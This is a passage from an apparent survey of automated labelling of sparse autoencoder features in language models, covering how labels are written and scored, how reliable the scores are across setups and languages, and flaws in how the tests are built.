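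They propose two ways to write an output label without activating examples. VocabProj converts the decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ into one score per token in the model's vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

LayerNorm rescales the model's final activations, and the matrix $W_U$ then turns them into token scores. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange instead runs the model on 32 random passages with the feature held at a high strength, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods take little compute compared with finding the strongest examples, which took Puri and colleagues 524 GPU-hours for a single SAE with 16,384 features.

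Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, they strengthened the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge then picked the set of continuations that best fitted the label, so a random guess would be right one time in three.

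Labels from activating examples usually did better on the input test, and output labels usually did better on the output test. Combining all three methods worked best overall, and for Gemma 2 it beat the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests. The input test is lenient, since any difference in the right direction counts as a pass, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy. However, Puri and colleagues found the same pattern using different scores. Labels listing the ten tokens a feature promotes most had the highest faithfulness of the four methods they compared (0.29, against 0.21 for the others) and the lowest clarity (0.38).

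Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the input and output labels of 100 SAE features to see how often they differed. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. So for about a third of these features, either label alone would leave out something important.

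Output labels can also help find inputs that activate features that never fired in the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and tried 1,600 prompts on each, written from the output labels or assembled from the promoted or suppressed tokens. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features in SAEs trained on the residual stream, but only 9% of those in SAEs trained on the output of single MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token. Such input is rare in practice, and with so many attempts, random tokens might have activated some of the features too. The experiment shows that many "dead" features can fire, but it is weaker evidence that their output labels are right.

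Some features may have no clear meaning in terms of either input or output tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares each feature's encoder direction with the model's input tokens and its decoder direction with the output tokens, and counts how often the best-matching tokens form a coherent group. In Llama 3.1 8B, coherent input groups were common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. Coherent output groups were almost absent in the first layers but appeared for over half the features in the last layer. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features had a coherent output group on average. These percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set from the scores in a single layer, but the trend across layers changed little when they moved the cutoffs.

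Features without such a group may still matter. For example, a feature can change which earlier words the next layer attends to, and a list of promoted tokens would not show this.

### The same meaning in another script

Explainers work mostly from English text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether features and their labels hold up in other languages. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without changing the words.

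Karne took 300 English sentences with professional Russian and Serbian translations, added paraphrases that native speakers checked, and ran everything through Gemma 3 27B and its SAEs. For each text, Karne recorded the set $F$ of features active at the last token. The overlap between two texts $s$ and $s'$ is the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number active in at least one of the texts:

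$$J=\frac{|F(s)\cap F(s')|}{|F(s)\cup F(s')|}$$

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text has 22 active features, the average Karne found in one middle layer, paraphrases share about 12 features and unrelated sentences about 5. The same Serbian text written in two scripts had an overlap of 0.73.

Karne then selected pairs of a feature and a sentence. In each pair, the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and its Neuronpedia label described a meaning rather than a word form or a language. The miss rate is the share of these pairs in which the feature did not fire on another version of the sentence.

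| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian is 30.1%, about four times the English rate and twice the Russian rate. Karne's choice of pairs probably exaggerates both gaps, because the English and Russian versions in the table are rewordings of texts on which the feature had already fired. Karne accepts this and treats the gaps as upper bounds. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids the problem, because neither was used to select the pairs. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text, with a 95% interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Karne suggests this is because the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic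 in training.

The formula for the miss rates contains no label, although Karne presents them as failures of labels. The labels served only to choose which features to count, and leaving out that step barely changed the results. The table therefore shows that features work less well in Serbian, but not whether their labels are right. As one would expect, labels from Claude and from Gemini also led to nearly the same ratio between the scripts.

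In a smaller check of the labels, Karne read 60 cases in which a feature had missed a Serbian sentence. The label fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept at all in only 58%. One feature, labelled "airport", fired on a sentence about Timbuktu's airport in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. This label names the right concept, but the feature covers less of it than the label implies. Another feature, labelled "historical events", missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. The label gives no reason to expect the feature to fire on this sentence in any language, so it doesn't correctly explain why the feature fired on the other versions. Karne was the only annotator and knew which script each feature had missed.

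The overlap between feature sets can't separate these two problems. It is an average over features, so it can be well above chance even if many features fail to carry over. Some misses may not be failures, since another feature may represent the same meaning in Serbian, as Karne acknowledges. Because Karne looked only at the last token, a feature that fired on "airport" and then switched off would also count as a miss.

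A clearer test would have people mark which Serbian sentences contain the labelled concept, then check whether the feature fires at each token. If the feature stays off when the concept is present, the label is too broad. If it fires when the concept is absent, the label describes the wrong thing or only part of what the feature responds to. Karne's proposal to give explainers examples in several languages could make labels more accurate, but it would not make the features more general.

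### Explainers that revise their labels

In the standard pipeline, the explainer writes one label and gets no feedback on its quality. Several newer designs add this feedback. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent that proposes several labels for a feature, tests them against the feature's activations and refines them.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, detect labels that are too broad by using close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature. If feature 1,207 were labelled "numbers", the sentence "Flight 200 leaves at noon" would expose the mistake, but a random sentence about the weather would not. Their labels can also have several components, for features with more than one meaning, and their explainer refines a label step by step, exploring alternatives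 in a tree. They report that the multi-component format and the tree search both improve labels, and that close negatives reveal biases in existing methods. Close negatives can't show that a label is too narrow, because that requires activating examples the label doesn't cover, such as the recipes.

Other groups train a model to write labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and trains that model to describe the feature. The model first learns from existing Neuronpedia labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. Training then makes high-scoring labels more likely and reduces the likelihood of labels that are plausible but score lower. A second round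 repeats the process with the improved model.

He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer on two layers in each of three models. Their main measure, generative accuracy, measures whether texts written from a label activate the feature. SAEExplainer beat the best alternative, Neuronpedia labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points in all six layers. Some gain was expected because SAEExplainer's training reward is very close to this measure. More convincingly, SAEExplainer also had the highest score in five of the six layers on the output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which it had not been trained on.

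The reward may encourage narrow labels, because it counts only the strongest activation. For feature 1,207, "dosages of medicines" would score higher than "measured amounts in instructions", since texts about medicine activate the feature most. For example, one published label names the Dart programming language, one of its libraries, a particular file and several technical terms. A text written from this label activated its feature at 135.5, far above the recorded maximum of 80.6, while a text written from the vague Neuronpedia label ("coding syntax and elements related to web development") did not activate it at all. The long label is better for triggering the feature, but it may describe only the feature's strongest activations.

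In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) aim mainly to save computation. Their model also receives only the decoder direction, but they train it on 12,000 to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that an automatic judge has rated as good. After training, it can label new features without a search for activating examples, including features from other SAEs and, with a small adapter, from other language models.

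The score is how often a judge finds that the new label agrees with Neuronpedia's. For the largest model, the score was 56% at layer 16 on features with especially reliable labels, and 24.5% at layer 53, where the model had half as many training labels. For the smallest model, it fell to 7% or less in the deepest layer tested. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement does not prove a label correct, because the Neuronpedia labels are themselves inferred from examples. A model trained on labels that describe only a feature's strongest activations will probably learn to write labels that do the same.

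## Scoring a label

Scoring methods differ in what the scorer must predict from the label and in which texts it reads, so the same label can score well on one test and badly on another.

### Predicting when a feature fires

The oldest method is simulation, which OpenAI used for neurons in 2023. If $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ the one the scorer predicts from the label, the score is their correlation over all tokens of all the texts:

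$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and a random one about 0. Most texts don't activate a given feature at all, so simulation usually uses a "top-and-random" mix of texts that activate the feature most strongly and texts chosen at random.

Simulation is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs at least $3,600 by simulation, compared with about $600 to $700 for two simpler methods that ask only whether a feature is active. In detection, the scorer reads the label and five texts with nothing highlighted, and answers yes or no for each. In fuzzing, every text has some highlighted tokens, and the scorer judges whether all of them fit the label. The highlights mark the active tokens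 in activating texts and arbitrary tokens in the others. Both methods can use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on activating and non-activating texts:

$$\mathrm{BA}=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ is the number of activating texts that the scorer accepts, and $FN$ is the number it rejects. $TN$ is the number of non-activating texts that it rejects, and $FP$ is the number it accepts. When there are equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5.

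Embedding scoring compares the embedding of the label with those of the texts, rather than comparing the texts with each other as example embedding scoring (described earlier) does. The score is the AUROC, here the probability that a random activating text is closer to the label than a random non-activating one. The method costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.32, less than half that of fuzzing.

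Paulo and colleagues also scored random labels to measure what labels score by chance. The table gives median scores, and Llama wrote the real labels.

| Method | What the scorer does | Random labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Detection | Decides whether a text activates the feature | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the highlighted tokens fit the label | 0.51 | 0.76 |
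| Embedding | Ranks texts by similarity to the label | 0.51 | 0.67 |

A detection score of 0.74 may look like a good mark, but it is only about halfway between chance and perfection.

The methods often disagree about individual labels. Across 800 labels, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection. One feature, whose label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer easily recognized a linking verb when "is" was highlighted, but without the highlight it had to identify which sentences qualified, using a label too vague about the context to help. A feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could distinguish a web address from other text but couldn't predict which part of the address activates the feature.

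### Predicting what a feature does to the output

Intervention scoring tests a label against the feature's effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues take 30 prompts that activate the feature and let the model continue each one by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer then reads each text and calculates how likely the label is as a description of what the text has an unusual amount of. The score is the average increase in the label's log probability:

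$$S=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\ln P(\ell\mid u_j)-\ln P(\ell\mid v_j)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the label, $n$ is the number of prompts, $u_j$ is the text that follows prompt $j$ with the feature strengthened, and $v_j$ is the text that follows it normally. If the label has probability 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, that pair contributes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. An unrelated label should score close to 0. To measure this baseline, Paulo and colleagues shuffled the labels among features, and the real labels scored higher than the shuffled ones.

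Scores also depend on the strength of the intervention. A strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same few words after any prompt, which makes almost any feature easy to label. Scores are therefore comparable only if the interventions change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. In their output test, He and colleagues instead compare each feature with random ones.

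A label can pass one kind of test and fail the other because earlier layers determine when a feature fires and later layers determine its effect. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its input label scored only 0.6 on detection. They also found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores. Because they used a different label for each test, this shows only that features that are harder to describe by their inputs tend to be a little easier to describe by their effects.

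*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied both kinds of test to the same labels. The first test checks whether a neuron fires on all texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. The second intervenes on the neuron and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the neuron carries that concept. GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second.

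### The choice of negatives

Suppose a feature fires only on Latin legal phrases such as "habeas corpus", and its label is "legal text". A detection test uses five activating texts and five random negatives, on subjects such as gardening and football. The scorer accepts the activating texts, rejects the negatives and gets 10 out of 10. If we replace four of the negatives with contracts and court rulings that contain no Latin, the scorer accepts these too, because they are legal texts. The score falls to 6 out of 10, although the label and feature haven't changed.

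A label has high recall if it covers most of the texts that activate the feature, and high precision if most of the texts it covers activate the feature. "Legal text" has perfect recall but poor precision. Randomly chosen negative examples hardly test precision. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives a real example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A label that covered every "stop" still got a high score. EleutherAI describes the opposite error with a similar feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "don't" is precise but has low recall.

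Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a handful of random negatives will rarely include one that resembles the texts on which the feature fires. Several groups therefore look for harder negatives, such as the close negatives of Ma and colleagues. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires, and reports separate AUROCs for these and for random negatives. Separate figures are better than a single average because a large gap between them suggests that the label is too broad.

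McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a score for whether a label distinguishes a feature from its closest neighbours. For a feature $f$ with label $E$, take the $k$ features $g$ that most often fire on the same texts. For each, draw a text $t^+$ on which only $f$ fires and a text $t^-$ on which only $g$ fires. If $J(t,E)$ is the scorer's estimate that a text $t$ fits the label, the score is

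$$S_{\text{disc}}=\frac1k\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+,E)>J(t^-,E)\big]$$

Guessing scores 0.5. The label "legal text" would also score about 0.5 if the Latin feature's neighbours were features for contracts and court rulings. McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs of texts each, which takes about 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet tried the score on real labels.

To show why such a score is needed, McCann reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". But the features came from two models and many layers, and many concerned the same area of grammar, so a random sample might share labels less often. Shared labels can also be correct, since features in different layers may all respond to plural nouns. McCann also proposes a method that takes less work, which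 divides each detection score by the number of features with the same label. This would reduce the score of even a perfect "plural nouns" label to 0.01.

### Clues in the construction of the test

A scorer could also get a good score without using the label, if the way the test was built makes the two groups of texts distinguishable. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in public data. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features, activating texts had an average of 1.9 highlighted tokens and negatives had 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that is given the number of highlighted tokens per negative in a test and accepts every text with a different number. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

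Simulation data contain a similar clue. In OpenAI's published data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly always come first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every other token gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which had the labels. Repeating a test does not expose such clues. Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing was the least stable score when they varied the settings of the labelling process, but a clue present under every setting would not add to that variation.

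There is little evidence that the scorers used these clues. GPT-4 did not receive the order of the texts. When Chen gave negatives the same pattern of highlights as activating texts, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. The evidence is less clear for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token had no highlight. It may have relied on position, but such texts may also be harder to judge.

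Published rankings of features may therefore be right, but a high score alone is not evidence that the label helped. A better check is to score the same texts again with labels from other features. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. On newly cut texts without the position clue, Jev's average simulation score was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

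### Rare features

Detection tests usually contain similar numbers of activating and non-activating texts, whereas in ordinary use nearly all texts are non-activating. Let $p$ be the share of texts on which a feature fires. Suppose a scorer with the label accepts a share $s$ of those texts (its sensitivity) and rejects a share $c$ of the others (its specificity). The share of accepted texts that really activate the feature is then

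$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

If both $s$ and $c$ are 95%, balanced accuracy is 0.95, but precision can be much lower when the feature is rare. If the feature fires on 100 of 100,000 texts, the scorer finds 95 of them but also wrongly accepts 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 texts. Precision is then 95 out of 5,090, or about 1.9%, so someone using the label to search for texts that activate the feature would get about 50 false positives for each correct result.

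Higher accuracy on a small test gives only limited reassurance. A scorer that rejects all 100 random negatives could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3%, which would mean a precision of about 3%. For even half the hits to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%, and confirming that would take thousands of negatives.

### FADE's four scores

No single number can distinguish a vague label from a feature with several meanings, so Puri and colleagues use the four FADE scores introduced in the previous section. For clarity, a language model writes texts from the label. If $a_c$ is the feature's activation on one of those texts and $a_n$ its activation on a random natural sentence, clarity is

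$$G=\big|\,2\Pr[a_c>a_n]-1\,\big|$$

The score is 0 at chance and 1 if the two groups separate completely. Because it is an absolute value, neurons whose activation reliably falls when the concept is present also score high.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural sentences only. A language model reads 500 of them, 50 with the strongest activations and 450 from lower ranges, and rates how clearly each expresses the labelled concept. FADE then drops the partial matches and compares the clear matches with the sentences that don't match at all.

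Purity uses the same ratings but asks whether anything else activates the feature strongly. It is the average precision,

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are precision and recall if one treats every activation above threshold $j$ as a sign of the concept. The chance level is roughly the share of rated sentences that fit the label, so it is higher for labels about common things.

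For faithfulness, Puri and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50 and let the model write. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest share of continuations that express the concept at any factor, and $R_0$ the share with the feature switched off, faithfulness is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

An increase from 10% to 55% gives a score of 0.5. A feature with no effect should score about 0, though choosing the best of several factors raises the score slightly.

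Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly on the same ratings. Suppose 10 of 500 sentences fit the label, but ten sentences about football results activate the feature even more strongly. The fitting sentences activate it more strongly than 480 of the other 490, so responsiveness is 0.96. Purity is only 0.33, because the ten strongest activations are all on football sentences.

Puri and colleagues found this pattern in labels with high simulation scores. They compared all of Transluce's labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with the 10% that had the highest simulation scores. The top 10% had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness, and lower purity. Puri and colleagues' own labels for the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They suspect this is because Transluce had trained its explainer on labels chosen for their simulation scores.

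For example, Transluce labelled neuron 5183 as responding to names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The label had a simulation score of 0.77 but a purity close to zero. Such names do activate the neuron, but so do the word "is" in some contexts and certain patterns in code. Puri and colleagues' label, about the word "is", had much higher purity. Some of that gain probably comes from a higher chance level, because "is" occurs in far more sentences than "Bryson" does. Neither label covers everything that activates the neuron.

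Several SAE features show how to read the four scores together.

| Feature | What Puri and colleagues found | Low scores | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Fires on "under someone's belt", but the label is "belt" | Clarity | Vague label |
| 475 | Fires on only some uses of "self" in code, and on a few other tokens, but the label is about "self" in general | Clarity | Vague, incomplete label |
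| 10647 | The label is far too broad | Responsiveness and purity | Vague label |
| 1776 | Fires strongly on "each", but also on many unrelated words | Clarity and purity | Mixed feature |
| 7657 | The label names the main concept, but other things activate the feature too | Purity | Mixed feature |

The label "belt" probably has high responsiveness because few natural sentences mention belts, so the test contains hardly any counterexamples. A low purity score can come from a vague label, as for feature 10647, or from a mixed feature, as for feature 7657. In the second case, the label still has high responsiveness.

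The four scores can't identify every cause of a bad label. Feature 3286 in a larger SAE fires on line breaks, which Puri and colleagues had removed from their corpus. The explainer was therefore given only unrelated sentences, and it labelled the feature as mathematical expressions and numbers. Low scores show that this label is bad, but someone has to look at texts with line breaks to find out why.

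### Testing the metrics themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 metrics detect wrong labels. It starts with a simple example, in which a neuron fires on pets and the test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

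| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right label.

The two general tests extend this idea by altering a correct label. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the inputs the label covers, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases, both on real neurons and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

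| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Passes both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Often misses labels that are too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, correlation on top-and-random texts |
| Often misses labels that are too narrow | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC, difference in mean activation |
| Fails both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation |
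| Inconclusive | Inverse AUPRC, weighted mutual information |

The "inverse" metrics treat the activation as a prediction of the concept rather than the other way round.

Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000, and its label is broadened from exactly those texts to include an equal number of others. The feature then fires on only half the texts that fit the label, so F1, which combines precision and recall, falls from 1 to 0.67. But the added texts are only about a thousandth of those on which the feature doesn't fire, so balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, too little to count as a change.

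Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy, embedding scoring uses AUROC, and simulation usually runs on top-and-random texts, so all four are prone to miss labels that are too broad. This result applies to random negatives, because the test adds inputs at random. With hard negatives, balanced accuracy can detect a broad label, as in the legal example. FADE's clarity and responsiveness are rescaled versions of inverse AUROC and are prone to miss labels that are too narrow. Purity corresponds to inverse AUPRC, which did well on the missing-labels test, but that test removes inputs at random. If a label leaves out only weak activations, as "dosages of medicines" does for feature 1,207, purity can remain perfect.

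In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons and other units whose concepts they knew, such as the outputs of image classifiers. They checked whether each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but dropped to 0.66 on top-and-random texts. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, AUROC 0.77 and rank correlation only 0.09. These units are not SAE features, and many represent more common concepts than an SAE feature would. Oikarinen and colleagues regard their tests as a minimum standard. Cosine similarity, for example, passed them but can change a lot if a constant is added to all activations.

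Better metrics also cost more. If a feature fires on one text in 1,000, a scorer estimating F1 from a random sample would have to read about 100,000 texts to see 100 activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* leaves the problem to future work, citing the cost of measuring precision with GPT-4.

### When every label scores near chance

Low scores can be as hard to interpret as high ones. In a small 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two labels for each of 40 features of an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. It based one label on the feature's five strongest examples and the other on another model's written descriptions of the activations behind those examples. A newer Claude model scored the labels by detection and fuzzing, using the sixth to fifteenth strongest examples as the activating texts. Both kinds of label scored close to chance.

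The labels may have been too narrow. One feature's label mentioned Redbubble, a website for selling printed goods, which fitted the three strongest examples. But the seventh was a note about software fixes and the eighth an article about an Indian bandit, so the feature itself may also respond to unrelated topics. Using only the strongest examples is unlikely to explain such low scores by itself, since labels that Paulo and colleagues' explainer wrote from such examples had median scores of 0.72 on detection and 0.73 on fuzzing, though for a different model and SAE. The test may therefore also be faulty. Scoring a few features with obvious labels, such as one that fires only on a single word, would help check this. If those labels also scored near chance, the test would be at fault.

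## How much scores depend on the labelling setup

Two laboratories can score the same SAE feature differently because they chose different corpora, examples or language models. To measure the size of this effect, Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the setup at a time, scored the same features under each version, and compared the resulting variation with the variation between types of SAE.

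### The experiments

The study used SAEs from two language models. One has 16,384 features at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and the other has 65,536 features at layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. In the default setup, Gemini Flash wrote each label from the feature's ten strongest examples in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Gemini Flash also did the scoring in every setup.

| Part changed | Versions |
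|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random selections of 10 examples from each feature's 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Paraphrase | The original label and three rewordings by Gemini Flash |
| SAE architecture | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, and a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty |

A paraphrase changes only the wording of the label, but with a new corpus or draw, the explainer writes a new label and the scorer tests it on new texts.

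The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The study's version of simulation is unusual because the published prompt calls for one number per text, although the paper describes predicting an activation for every token. With one number per text, each simulation score would be a correlation over only a handful of values.

### How reliable the score of a single feature is

The table gives the ICC, the share of score variance due to stable differences between features. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

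| Part changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label makes little difference to simulation and detection, and detection also stays reliable when the explainer changes. Scores are much less reliable across new draws. No score has an ICC as high as 0.5, and the ICCs of simulation and purity are about zero, so a feature's simulation or purity score on one draw barely predicts its score on the next.

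For example, all five draws for feature 2208 of the Pythia SAE led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the label hardly changed, the new test texts must have caused most of the variation in the simulation scores.

Fuzzing does badly in every row, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. The poor result may be specific to the version of fuzzing used in this study, however. Average scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, while Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 with their own version. If labels barely beat chance on any feature, there are few stable differences for an ICC to detect.

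The paraphrase results may be slightly too good, because the same model reworded the labels and scored them. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, simulation and detection stayed at 0.80 or above, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

### Negative ICCs

An ICC estimate can be negative, even though the share of variance it estimates can't be. The numerator of the estimate is $MS_B-MS_W$, the mean square between features minus the mean square within them. If features have no stable differences, the two mean squares are equal on average, and sampling error makes the estimate negative about half the time. A value such as −0.02 then means the same as zero.

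The 95% intervals for simulation (−0.09 to −0.01) and purity (−0.11 to −0.05) on Apertus lie entirely below zero, so sampling error doesn't explain these results. An ICC can also turn negative if some draws raise or lower all features' scores together, and the average scores show that this happened. Such shifts increase $MS_W$ but not $MS_B$, because they move every feature's mean by the same amount.

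| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Van der Ben and colleagues write that averages are stable under most conditions and hide the instability of single features. Across draws, this is true of detection and fuzzing but not of simulation and purity. With at least 159 features per draw, chance would move an average simulation score by only about 0.02. The averages rise and fall in the same order for both SAEs, even though the SAEs were trained on different language models. Choosing examples at random for each feature would not produce this pattern. A more likely cause is something all features in a draw shared, such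 as a seed that picked the same ranks in the same order from every list of 100.

A rough correction for the shared shifts, based on the published averages and standard deviations, would raise the four negative ICCs to between 0.01 and 0.12, which is still very poor.

Chen got much more reliable scores from simulation. Jev, the commercial model mentioned in the previous section, scored 49 GPT-2 features on two different sets of texts, using the same labels for both. Each set mixed activating and non-activating texts, and Jev predicted an activation for every token. The features ranked similarly on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.73, and split-half reliability within each set was about 0.9. Simulation scores for single features can therefore be fairly reliable, at least when the label stays the same.

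### Whether the same features come out on top

Researchers often study only the highest-scoring features. To test whether these stay the same, van der Ben and colleagues list the top $k$ features under each of two conditions and compare the lists by their Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

Two random selections of $k$ features from $N$ would have an index of about $k/(2N-k)$. Dividing the observed index by this chance level gives the lift, which is 1 when the two are equal. With 250 features and $k=10$, the chance level is $10/490$, or 0.020. If the two lists share one feature, the index is $1/19$ and the lift is 2.6. If they share all ten, the lift is 49. The table gives the lift for $k=10$, again with Pythia first.

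| Part changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.7 / 1.0 | 4.3 / 9.2 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 3.9 / 4.6 |
| Draw | 0.8 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 2.2 |
| Explainer | 12.2 / 6.1 | 2.6 / 6.1 | 8.6 / 8.6 | 20.8 / 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 28.2 / 43.8 | 42.9 / 43.8 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 42.9 / 30.2 |

A researcher who picked the ten best features by simulation score would get an essentially unrelated list from the next draw.

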